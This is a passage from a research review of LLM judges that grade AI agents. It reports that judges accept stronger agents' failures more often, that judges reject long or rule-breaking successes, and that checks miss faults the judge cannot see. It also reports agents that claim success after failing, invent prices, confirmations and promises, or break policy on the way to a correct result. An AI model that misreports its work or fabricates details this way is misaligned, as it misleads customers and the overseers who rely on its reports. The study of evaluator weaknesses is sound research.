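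Judges also recognise stronger agents' successes somewhat more often, but this increase is too small to offset the increase in accepted failures. The Youden contrast, which is an agent's success contrast minus its failure contrast, falls as agents' success rates rise, with an average correlation of −0.75. The judges therefore tell good patches from bad ones less reliably when a stronger agent wrote them.

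Li checked several simpler explanations. Weak agents sometimes submit empty patches, which every judge rejects, but leaving these out only weakened the average correlations to 0.78 and −0.69. Statistical bias is also an unlikely explanation. Li shuffled each judge's verdicts 200 times among patches with the same issue and label, and no shuffle produced correlations close to the observed ones. Some Gemini requests failed repeatedly on a handful of issues, but dropping those issues barely changed the results.

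### A second family of coding agents

All 35 agents share one scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. To test whether the pattern depends on the scaffold, Li repeated the measurement with eight submissions that used another one, OpenHands. These agents resolved between 50% and 73% of the issues. The same three judges read their patches with the same prompt.

The correlations were even stronger, averaging 0.94 for the failure contrast and −0.94 for the Youden contrast. Of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents, only four would give an association with false acceptance as strong as the observed one. Leaving out any single agent made little difference. The contrast averaged 18 to 28 points higher for the four stronger agents than for the four weaker ones, depending on the judge.

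Li designed this follow-up after seeing the first results, but fixed the agents, the prompt and the test before looking at the new verdicts. The follow-up is good evidence that the gradient isn't peculiar to mini-SWE-agent. It's much weaker evidence about other coding tasks, because it reuses the same 250 issues. If something unusual about those issues or their tests caused the original pattern, the follow-up would probably reproduce it.

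The eight submissions also use different models and computing budgets, and they date from different months. With only eight agents, any property that happens to improve along with success would show nearly the same correlation.

### How a judge that looks strict passes a strong agent's failures

Suppose a developer checks a judge on a weak agent's runs before using it to grade a strong agent's. The weak agent solves 20 tasks in 100 and the strong agent solves 70. For simplicity, assume failures come in two types. The judge rejects every obvious failure, such as an empty patch or an edit to an unrelated file, but accepts three-quarters of the subtle ones, such as a tidy fix that misses one case. It accepts 90% of successes from either agent.

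| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 70 |
| Obvious failures | 72 | 10 |
| Subtle failures | 8 | 20 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Successes the judge accepts | 18 of 20 | 63 of 70 |
| Youden index | 0.825 | 0.40 |
| Judged success rate | 24% | 78% |

The judge accepts only 7.5% of the weak agent's failures, so the developer expects it to accept about two of the strong agent's 30 failures, but it accepts 15. The judge accepts each type of failure at the same rate for both agents, but most of the strong agent's failures are subtle, and the judge often accepts subtle failures. The weak agent produced so few of these that the check hardly tested the judge on them.

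Repeating the check wouldn't help, because the judge would be grading the same labelled runs from the weak agent and would again accept about 7.5% of the failures.

The problem is also hard to see in the usual summary figures. The judge's precision is higher for the strong agent (81%) than for the weak one (75%), even though the judge catches a much smaller share of the strong agent's failures. The strong agent's judged score is only eight points too high because the agent has few failures for the judge to accept. But a developer using the judge to find those failures will miss half of them.

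In this example, stronger agents' failures are more often subtle. The same pattern would explain the gradient on SWE-bench, but Li's study didn't classify the failures, so evidence for it has to come from other work.

### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

The idea is easier to test on problems with known answers, because each solution can be labelled by comparing its answer with the correct one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The problems were 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on academic subjects and 901 in reasoning from text. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the judges read a sample that mixed correct and incorrect solutions.

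The researchers measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. This kept a strong model's errors from looking harder to catch merely because they came from harder problems. The same concern motivates Li's within-task contrast.

In all three subject areas, nearly every judge caught fewer errors as the solving model got stronger. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Judges recognised most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, and did so slightly more often when the model was strong.

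Zhou and colleagues then examined the models' mistakes. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which a judge could notice without solving the problem. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that point. The researchers had another language model look for surface errors such as contradictions, and it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions. That model's counts may be biased, but the explanation fits the examples.

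*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a similar result in a smaller comparison on harder mathematics. Judges check each step of solutions to open-ended problems at the limit of what models can solve. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions by all three models. Every judge found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at these problems, than in those by the other two.

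Unlike an agent's trajectory, a written solution involves no tools, screenshots or failed commands, and its final answer is right or wrong. These experiments show that a gradient can arise without faulty tests, long runs or unclear definitions of success, which makes it harder to attribute the gradient on SWE-bench to that benchmark's flaws. They don't prove that the same thing happens with patches or web tasks.

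### A failed prediction about near misses

If convincing failures resemble successes, judges may also accept more failures on tasks that most agents solve. An agent that fails such a task may have come close, and a judge might mistake its near miss for a success. Failures on tasks that no agent solves may be further from the goal and easier to reject.

Results on AgentRewardBench fitted this idea. The language-model judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Part of the difference arose because the tasks come from several benchmarks and the agents fail different ones. After Li adjusted for that, the association was about half as strong and clearly above zero for only four of the 15 evaluators.

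Li predicted the same pattern for SWE-bench and found the opposite. False acceptance of failed patches was lower on issues that all the other agents resolved than on issues that none of them resolved, by 48 points for Gemini, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. After adjusting for differences between agents and repositories, the gaps shrank to between 20 and 24 points, still clearly different from zero.

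One possible reason is that an issue most agents can fix often has an easily recognised fix, so a judge can see when a patch lacks it. When almost no agent can fix an issue, the judge may not know what a correct fix looks like either and may accept any patch that seems reasonable. This explanation was proposed after the result was known, and it doesn't account for the opposite pattern on the web tasks. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between problem difficulty and judge accuracy. Their judges were better at recognising correct solutions to easy problems, but difficulty didn't predict how well they caught errors.

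The prediction also relied on an imperfect measure, the share of other agents that solve a task. That share reflects how easy the task is but doesn't show how close a particular failed run came to success. An agent can fail an easy issue by submitting nothing, or fail a hard one by a single line. The reversal therefore shows that judges don't always accept more failures on tasks other agents can solve. Li didn't measure how close each failed run came to success, so near misses may still fool judges.

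The reversal changes how to read each benchmark's overall rates. On AgentRewardBench, judges are more lenient on tasks that other agents solve. Weaker agents fail more of these tasks, which partly offsets the capability gradient. On SWE-bench, judges are more lenient on issues that few agents resolve. Stronger agents' failures tend to be on these issues, which adds to the gradient. The spread from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol therefore overstates how differently that judge treats two agents on the same issue.

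### Could faulty tests explain the gradient?

The main objection to the SWE-bench result is that some of the strong agents' "failures" may be correct patches that faulty tests rejected, in which case the judge would be right to accept them.

The objection is a strong one, because even tests with the same error rate for every agent would make a judge seem to accept more failures from stronger agents. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 5% of correct patches. If an agent writes 80 correct patches in 100, the tests reject four of them, so four of its 24 recorded failures are actually correct. If another agent writes 20 correct patches in 100, the tests reject one, so one of its 81 recorded failures is correct. A perfect judge would therefore accept 17% of the first agent's recorded failures and 1% of the second's.

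To test the objection, Li used the GPT-5.5 check of 489 patches. For each of the 35 agents, the check included five patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted. GPT-5.5 rated 23.4% of these correct. In nearly half of those cases, it noted that the tests might require something not specified in the issue.

This share didn't rise with the agents' success rates (the rank correlation was −0.003), though it should have if faulty tests explained the gradient. Five patches per agent are too few to reveal a weak trend, but they would probably have revealed a strong one.

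Wrong labels can't explain the gradient either if they make up the same share of each agent's accepted patches. Suppose one hypothetical agent has 60 accepted patches among 100 recorded failures and another has 10 among 100. If 23.4% of the accepted patches are really correct for both agents, removing them leaves about 46 accepted of 86 failures for the first agent, or 53%, and about 8 of 98 for the second, or 8%. For the first agent's rate to fall to 8%, about 57 of its 60 accepted patches would have to be correct.

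Li made a similar correction for all 35 agents, allowing for wrong labels among both failures and successes. The average false acceptance rates fell by two to four percentage points. The correlation between overall false acceptance and success rate changed little. It stayed at 0.89 for Gemini and fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.90 to 0.89 for GPT-6 Sol.

These checks make faulty tests an unlikely explanation for most of the gradient, but they depend on GPT-5.5, which may miss the same mistakes as the judges, especially in strong agents' patches. If it relies too heavily on the maintainers' fix, it will also reject valid alternatives, and stronger agents may write more of those. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, who had not yet labelled any when the results appeared.

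Expert labels on web tasks are open to dispute as well. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had called successes and counted eight as failures under their own definition of success. The sample is too small to compare agents, and part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. Still, the result suggests that careful human labels would reduce the doubt about the coding results but not remove it.

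### What differs between strong and weak agents besides capability

None of these studies varied an agent's capability while keeping everything else the same. Submissions on a public leaderboard come from different companies and dates, and they differ in writing style, patch length and compute. Newer models tend to be stronger, and they may also write code that resembles the judges' training data. If a judge responds to any of these features, its error rate would correlate with agents' success rates even if capability had no effect.

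The judges may also have seen some SWE-bench issues and their official fixes in training, since both are public. A judge that has memorized a fix might reject patches that look different and accept similar-looking patches that contain a mistake. If stronger agents' failed patches resemble the official fix more closely, memorization could contribute to the gradient. Li's data can't separate this effect from the ordinary difficulty of spotting a subtle bug.

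A judge's errors also depend on its input. Li's coding judges saw only the issue and the patch. A judge that could run the code might catch many of the subtle failures. One that read the full trajectory might notice a failed test, but it might also accept a false claim by the agent, as happened on web tasks. When Li added the agent's final message to the judge's input in a randomised experiment, false acceptance didn't rise on average. The large differences between agents had appeared without that message, so confident closing statements can't have caused them.

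Not every judge in Li's study shows this gradient. On τ-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeds more often than GPT-4o, and three of the four judges accepted its failed conversations 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, accepted GPT-4o's failures about five points more often. Its larger error on this benchmark was rejecting many of Sonnet's successes.

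## Whose successes are rejected: long runs and habits the reference ignores

A judge can also misgrade an agent by marking successful runs as failures. This error lowers strong agents' scores more, because more of their runs succeed. Judges seem to reject successful runs more often when the runs are long, and when the agent breaks a written rule that the reference label ignores. The evidence on length is limited, but one case of rule-breaking is well documented.

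### Long runs

Ameur and colleagues report that judges recognise successes far less often on long web runs. The figures come from an earlier analysis that split the runs in AgentRewardBench's public data into thirds by length. AER is an older judge design for web agents.

| Judge | Successes recognised, shortest third | Successes recognised, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
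| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

All three judges therefore rejected more than half of the real successes among the longest runs. But Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and cite no source for it, so readers can't check how it grouped the runs or how many successes each group held. The three rates for the longest third would fit a group of 44 successes, with the judges recognising 8, 16 and 21 of them. In a group that small, each rate could be off by 10 to 15 points, but the reported drops are much larger.

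Such a judge penalises whichever agent has a larger share of long successes. At the GPT-4o judge's rates, and leaving out runs of middling length, it would recognise 78% of an agent's successes if 80% of them were short, but 62% if half were. If two such agents each solved 40% of their tasks, this difference alone would put the second agent's judged success rate about six points behind the first's.

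The drop doesn't show that length causes the rejections, because long runs tend to come from harder tasks, and some benchmarks need more steps than others. An agent that recovers from several mistakes also leaves a record of failed attempts, which may lead a judge to reject the run. The longest third includes "capped" runs, presumably those that hit a step limit, and these may lack a closing message reporting that the task was done. Length is also a reasonable warning sign. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, all nine models generally succeeded less often on longer runs. A judge that treats length as evidence of failure will often be right, but it will wrongly reject long runs that succeeded.

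Judges may reject some successes because of how designers shorten their input. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which also uses AgentRewardBench, judges received no screenshots. They received at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step and the first 12,000 characters of the final page's text outline. Cuts like these could remove the one line that confirms an order or a saved form.

Researchers could isolate the effect of length by showing a judge shorter and longer versions of the same run. Ameur and colleagues have preregistered an experiment that varies how runs are presented to the judge, but they haven't conducted it.

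Judges also do worse on long runs in other benchmarks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges grade each step of a run, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs. One Gemini model's accuracy fell much less when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests whether evaluators can tell better trajectories from worse ones. Their accuracy was stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Neither result separates rejected successes from accepted failures, so long runs could just as well lead judges to pass runs that failed.

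Results for the Operator agent suggest that judges can recognize success in long runs. Its runs were unusually long, but the figures Xue and colleagues published imply that their GPT-4o judge rejected only about 6% of Operator's successes, perhaps because the judge first picks out the relevant screenshots. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result for phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. At about the same cost, a GPT-5 mini judge was right on 91.2% of runs when it saw 16 fairly sharp screenshots and on 86.6% when it saw 192 blurry ones.

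### A judge that preferred the worse customer-service agent

The clearest case of unequal false rejection comes from τ-bench, where Li compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 47 airline and 108 retail tasks. Each agent attempted every task four times, so each of the four judges read 1,240 conversations.

In retail, Sonnet succeeded in 71% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, a gap of 9.0 points (95% interval 2.5 to 16.0). The judge, GPT-6 Sol, instead put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (interval 11.8 to 24.1). A developer who relied on this judge would have picked the worse agent, and would have had no warning from the interval, which excluded zero.

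Almost all of the judged gap came from the judge's unequal error rates on the two agents. Across their retail conversations, GPT-6 Sol's Youden index was only 0.11, so its general inaccuracy alone would have shrunk Sonnet's nine-point lead to about one point. The unequal error rates then moved the comparison nearly 19 points in GPT-4o's favour.

GPT-6 Sol rejected most of both agents' successful conversations across the two domains, including 350 of Sonnet's and 236 of GPT-4o's. Given the agents' success rates, that is about 90% of Sonnet's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. On the same tasks, the judge still recognised Sonnet's successes 22.8 percentage points less often, so the difference wasn't due to the agents succeeding at different tasks.

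The other three judges, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, erred in Sonnet's favour because they accepted its failed runs much more often than GPT-4o's. They ranked the two agents correctly in retail but put Sonnet's lead at 11 to 21 points. In airline, the reference gap was 2.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero with this many tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts gave Sonnet a 12.2-point lead, with an interval that excluded zero.

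So which agent benefited depended on the choice of judge. Averaged over the two agents, GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of failed conversations and rejected 19% of successful ones, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 7% and rejected 79%. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in the phone runs that nearly all judge designs got wrong. Judges built on one model mostly rejected successes, while those built on another mostly accepted failures.

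Combining the four judges helped on τ-bench because they erred in opposite directions. When Li counted a conversation as a success only if at least three judges accepted it, the error in the measured gap fell to 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks. But the judges split two against two on 27% of conversations, and counting those ties as successes exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points. The good result therefore depended on counting ties as failures, and a developer without reference labels would have had no way to know that this rule was the better one.

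### The rule behind the reversal

The cause is probably the τ-bench rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Agents typically break this rule by telling the customer "I'll look up your order" while sending the lookup request. The database check doesn't test for this, but Li prompted the judges to enforce the whole policy, including this rule.

By Li's count, Sonnet broke the rule in every conversation, and did so an average of 7.4 times in its successful retail conversations. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations, with an average of 0.5 times across all of them.

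In its explanations, GPT-6 Sol cited the same rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Sonnet's successes and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. In one retail conversation, the judge found that Sonnet had authenticated the customer, obtained confirmation and made all three requested changes correctly, but failed the conversation because Sonnet had combined messages with tool calls. It rejected GPT-4o's successes under other rules. For example, it failed one laptop exchange because GPT-4o hadn't reminded the customer to confirm that they had listed every item to be exchanged.

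Only about 111 of the 350 rejections cite the rule, but it could account for the whole difference between the agents. If GPT-6 Sol had accepted all the conversations where it cited the rule, it would have rejected about 61% of Sonnet's successes, less than the 68% it rejected for GPT-4o. This is an upper limit on the rule's effect, since the judge might have failed some of those conversations for another reason. Li also identified the citations by keyword, and the reason a model writes down may not be what determined its verdict. Deleting the rule from the policy and having the judge grade the same conversations again would settle the matter, but Li didn't do this.

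### Two standards of success

Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what counts as success. It predicted the published reference label poorly, but it may have ranked the agents correctly by the standard in its own prompt. Strictly applied, that standard fails all of Sonnet's conversations and 43% of GPT-4o's retail successes. GPT-4o's retail success rate could then be as high as 35%, while Sonnet's would be zero.

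This justifies the judge's ranking better than its individual verdicts. GPT-6 Sol passed about 40 of Sonnet's successes even though all of them broke the rule. It also rejected about two-thirds of GPT-4o's successes without citing the rule, though many of those conversations must have broken it too. The judge apparently detected the habit in Sonnet, which showed it constantly, but missed the same lapse where it was rare.

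In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) argue for the stricter standard. They call a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the right final state by breaking procedure, for example by skipping an authorisation step or inventing a confirmation. They ran three agents on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check each conversation on six points, including whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it accurately and reported data truthfully. A run that failed any check no longer counted as a success.

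| Agent | Retail, final state only | Retail, all checks passed | Airline, final state only | Airline, all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. In retail, the checks reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral. A judge that enforced the policy perfectly would therefore seem to penalise Mistral unfairly if researchers compared its verdicts with the database label.

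The reversal probably isn't caused by errors GPT-5 made when it checked the runs. People confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 violations it reported. If a tenth of the retail runs it disqualified were actually clean, Kimi would rise to about 30% and Mistral to about 21%, with Kimi still ahead. People reviewed only violations that GPT-5 had reported, so the reviews don't measure how many it missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents, which is a reason for caution about its own small drop.

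Many of these violations are more serious than Sonnet's habit of sending a message alongside a tool call, which needn't harm the customer. Mistral invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, which could mislead a customer even when the booking was right. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and never carried it out. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing check ignores severity, and they suggest weighting violations by risk. GPT-6 Sol's prompt had the same weakness, since any breach of policy failed the conversation.

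Giving a judge the policy can also make it too strict by human standards. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labelled 120 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with separate labels for task correctness and policy compliance. In 11 conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for instance by cancelling an ineligible reservation. A standard judge passed 10 or 11 of these, and a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations, which a stricter definition of success doesn't explain.

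Li considers the choice of standard a product decision that should come before calibrating the judge. A company that cares only about correct refunds should leave the turn-taking rule out of the judge's prompt. A company that needs agents to follow the rule should add it to the reference label, because otherwise it will count correct rejections as judge errors.

### False rejection and capability

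Judges accept more failures from stronger agents on both AgentRewardBench and SWE-bench, but the results for successes differ between the two. On AgentRewardBench, 12 of the 15 evaluators tended to recognise stronger agents' successes less often than weaker agents' successes on the same tasks. Across all 15, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often its successes were recognised averaged −0.43. This is weak evidence of a general tendency because it comes from only four agents. On SWE-bench, judges accepted stronger agents' successes somewhat more often, as Zhou and colleagues also found for written solutions.

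The judges' inputs may explain the disagreement. Li's coding judges were given only the issue and the final patch, so a long or untidy run couldn't count against a good fix. Most AgentRewardBench judges get at least some of the agent's intermediate steps, and the τ-bench judges get the whole conversation. This explanation would fit the results on length and turn-taking, but nobody has tested it by giving judges both kinds of input for the same coding runs.

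How strict a judge is also depends on what it is grading, so its strictness on one benchmark is a poor guide to how many successes it will reject on another. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of successful customer-service conversations but only 22% of the correct patches from a typical coding agent. The other two coding judges rejected about 10% and 13%.

### Valid solutions that a judge doesn't expect

A stronger agent might also lose credit for solving a task in an unusual way. Dorner and colleagues' proof shows how this could happen, since a judge that compares answers with its own will reject correct answers it wouldn't have given. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens to agents. None of the studies above sorted successful runs into conventional and unusual ones, which would be the natural first step.

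The closest evidence is GPT-5.5's review of patches that passed the tests but that most coding judges had rejected. GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges on about half of them, so many of the apparent false rejections may have been justified. If judges were rejecting good but unfamiliar work by strong agents, GPT-5.5 should have found fewer wrong patches among those agents' rejected successes. It found somewhat fewer, but the association was weak (a rank correlation of −0.26) and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 may also share any bias the judges have against alternatives to the maintainers' fix.

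*AgentProcessBench* documents the kind of mistake that would cause such rejections. Its judges sometimes marked correct steps as wrong because they read too much into a rule or assumed a constraint that didn't exist. The analysis doesn't show whether this happened more often with stronger agents.

The reference label itself can reject a valid alternative. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some of these, the benchmark's written criteria allowed the alternative, but its database check failed the agent for making any change. If a judge accepted such a run, its verdict would be counted as a false acceptance. If stronger agents find these alternatives more often, the flaw would add to the apparent capability gradient.

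## Experiments on confident language and failures that look like success

A judge may be more lenient toward an agent that ends a failed run with "Your refund has been processed" than toward one that admits it couldn't issue the refund. Comparing agents' ordinary runs can't show whether the wording is responsible, because agents that write differently also work differently. Several researchers have therefore changed what the judge sees or constructed their own failures. In the one randomised test, on coding agents, the closing message made little difference. Judges seem more likely to miss a failure because their input lacks the evidence or because noticing it requires comparing several steps.

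### Agents that report success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a *false success* if the agent reports finishing the task but the benchmark's check shows that it didn't. The study covers 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, by agents built on eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs.

Advani sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message. Words such as "successfully" marked a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" marked an admitted failure. This method labeled 616 failures as false successes and 753 as admitted failures. The other 361 had both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who checked 200 of the sorted runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

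The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the requested change should have worked, without checking that it had. Part of the spread may come from which kinds of tasks the agents failed. Such false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. An agent that failed mostly telecom tasks would therefore have a low share for that reason alone.

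Five judges then read 295 runs, a mix of false successes, true successes and admitted failures, under five prompts. With one prompt, the judges only had to say whether the agent had completed the task. Another was the same but left out the closing message. A third added a checklist, a fourth removed everything the agent had written to the customer, and a fifth had the judges go through the run turn by turn.

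Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani combined into one score. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well these scores separate false successes from true ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a more failure-like score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

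The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached 0.64, so it would put more than one pair in three in the wrong order. Three of the judges reached at most 0.63 even when they also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

Advani attributes the problem to wording. Three judges rated completion on a scale from 0 to 1, and they scored runs with assertive phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with phrases that admit failure. The comparison doesn't include neutrally worded runs, and the assertive runs apparently include real successes, which deserve higher scores.

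A cleaner comparison uses only failed runs. Across all judges and prompts, the AUROC for telling false successes from admitted failures was between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges rated the false success as more complete than the admitted failure in 70% to 82% of pairs. The pattern held when Advani removed explicit markers of failure, so the admission may not be the whole explanation. Agents that admit failure may also have done visibly less.

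### How equal treatment of wording produces unequal error

A judge can treat every agent's wording alike and still have error rates that depend on the agent. Suppose it accepts 60% of failures in which the agent claims success and 10% of all other failures, whichever agent produced them. These two rates are invented, but the shares of failures in which the agent claims success come from Advani.

| Per 100 failures | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
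|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 13 | 79 |
| Of these, judge accepts | 7.8 | 47.4 |
| Other failures | 87 | 21 |
| Of these, judge accepts | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| False acceptance rate | 16.5% | 49.5% |

The 33-point gap is the 66-point difference in how often the agents claim success multiplied by the 50-point difference in how often the judge accepts the two kinds of failure. If both agents truly succeed on 80% of tasks and the judge recognises 90% of successes, GPT-5.2 scores about 75% and Qwen about 82%.

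This calculation doesn't assume that the agent that claims success more often is more capable, so the error could favour a weak agent as easily as a strong one. The size of the real gap is unknown because Advani doesn't report the judges' error rates for each agent.

### Judging without the closing message

Removing the agent's confident closing messages, which might mislead judges, helped only a little. Averaged over the five judges, the AUROC for telling false from true successes rose from 0.53 to 0.56. Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, while DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. With roughly 100 runs in each group, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the changes could be noise. Removing all of the agent's messages gave an average of 0.54. Since the judges did poorly even with no confident wording to read, that wording can't be the main reason they failed to tell the two groups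 apart.

The test uses AUROC, which depends only on how the judge ranks the runs. Agents that succeed also tend to end with a confident message. If such messages raise the scores of true and false successes equally, removing them lowers both and leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though the judge now passes fewer failures. The published results therefore don't show how much the closing message affects false acceptance.

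A simple classifier trained on word counts did much better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. That suggests the transcripts contain usable clues. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, which the judges didn't have, and it may have learned some of the phrases Advani used to select the false successes.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database instead of writing a closing message, and the judges saw only the list of commands each agent had sent. The best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges took a long, complex series of actions as a sign of success, whether or not the actions changed anything.

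This result is harder to interpret than the one on τ²-bench. The AppWorld comparison contains only failed runs, some of which the agent recorded as successes and some as failures. A judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. Advani also did not vary the number of actions while keeping the rest of the run fixed, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

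### A randomised test on coding agents

Li tested the effect of the final message directly. The experiment covered 2,100 combinations of 21 coding agents and 100 issues. Three judges each graded every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The unrelated message shows whether extra text changes the verdict regardless of its content. The patch is identical in all three versions, so its quality can't explain a change in the verdicts.

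Li expected the agent's own message to raise false acceptance, but it didn't. Each row of the table is based on about 820 failed patches.

| Judge | Change in false acceptance with own message, in points | 95% interval | Own message compared with unrelated message, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 | +0.7 |

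None of these changes is statistically significant. Acceptance of correct patches also moved by no more than half a point.

The intervals rule out a large average effect. In the example above, a claim of success raised acceptance by 50 points. If it raised acceptance by only 3.5 points, the highest value in any of Li's intervals, the difference in wording between GPT-5.2 and Qwen would produce a gap of about two points.

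An average effect near zero could still hide differences between agents, which would distort a comparison of them. For the Gemini judge, the average effect for individual agents ranged from −20 to +11 points, a wider spread than chance would usually produce (p = 0.032). The other two judges showed no sign of this. The Gemini result may be a coincidence, given about 40 failed patches per agent and several comparisons of this kind. The judges also repeated their earlier verdict only 88% to 92% of the time when they graded the same bare patches again.

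### Why the two studies may differ

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Removing the closing message, the part of Advani's study closest to Li's experiment, also changed little. The large effects in Advani's study come from comparing different runs. An agent that admits failure may have given up early or handed the customer to a person, and a judge could reject the run for those actions. Randomisation rules out this kind of explanation.

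The judges also had different evidence. In coding tasks, a judge can check the patch itself against the issue and ignore the agent's description of it. In customer service, the work is a change in a database, which the judge has to infer from tool results scattered through the conversation. Advani's classifiers read transcripts that cut each tool result to 300 characters. If the judges read the same shortened text, they were missing some of the evidence and would have found an agent's summary harder to check.

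Conversations also contain more claims. An agent may tell the customer several times that it has updated an order, so deleting the last message leaves the earlier claims in place. The single message that Li added to a patch may have given the judge little information, since submitting a patch already implies that the agent considers the job done. An admission of failure would be more informative, but Li's experiment only compares having a message with having none, so it doesn't test how the effects of confident and modest messages differ.

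Advani found in a small test that rewording a closing message can change a judge's verdict on an otherwise identical conversation. Wording may therefore matter more in conversations than with patches. A researcher could measure its effect by randomising the wording of the same customer-service runs and reporting false acceptance separately for each agent.

### Faults that never reach the judge

A judge can also pass a failed run because nothing it reads shows the failure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A scripted agent follows the correct procedure every time. A program then changes one step of a correct run and replays it, so each faulty run has a clean original for comparison. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

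Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy, requests the policy for an invented product, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. The other two change the reply, because the agent either stops early with a holding message or adds an invented promise.

One judge, based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, was given only the customer's request and the final reply, so it couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with such faults, depending on the kind of fault. It flagged the clean originals, which gave it the same text, just as often.

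The judge appeared to detect faults because it tended to flag certain kinds of request, even when the agent handled them correctly. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the customer's item was non-refundable, the return period had expired or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that can occur only when a refund is due therefore seemed easy to catch.

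The table compares this judge with a second one that used the same model but read every step and had instructions to check each one. "Above clean" is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean originals flagged, calculated only for faults whose originals were also in the test set.

| Fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: above clean | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: above clean |
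|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right outcome | 43% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Reply unchanged, wrong outcome | 73% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Early stop | 100% | 66 points | 96% | 96 points |
| Invented promise | 50% | 16 points | 18% | 18 points |

For faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge has a Youden index of zero. It would give the same score to an agent that always skipped the eligibility check as to one that never skipped it. This follows from the test's design and would hold for any judge that reads only the request and reply.

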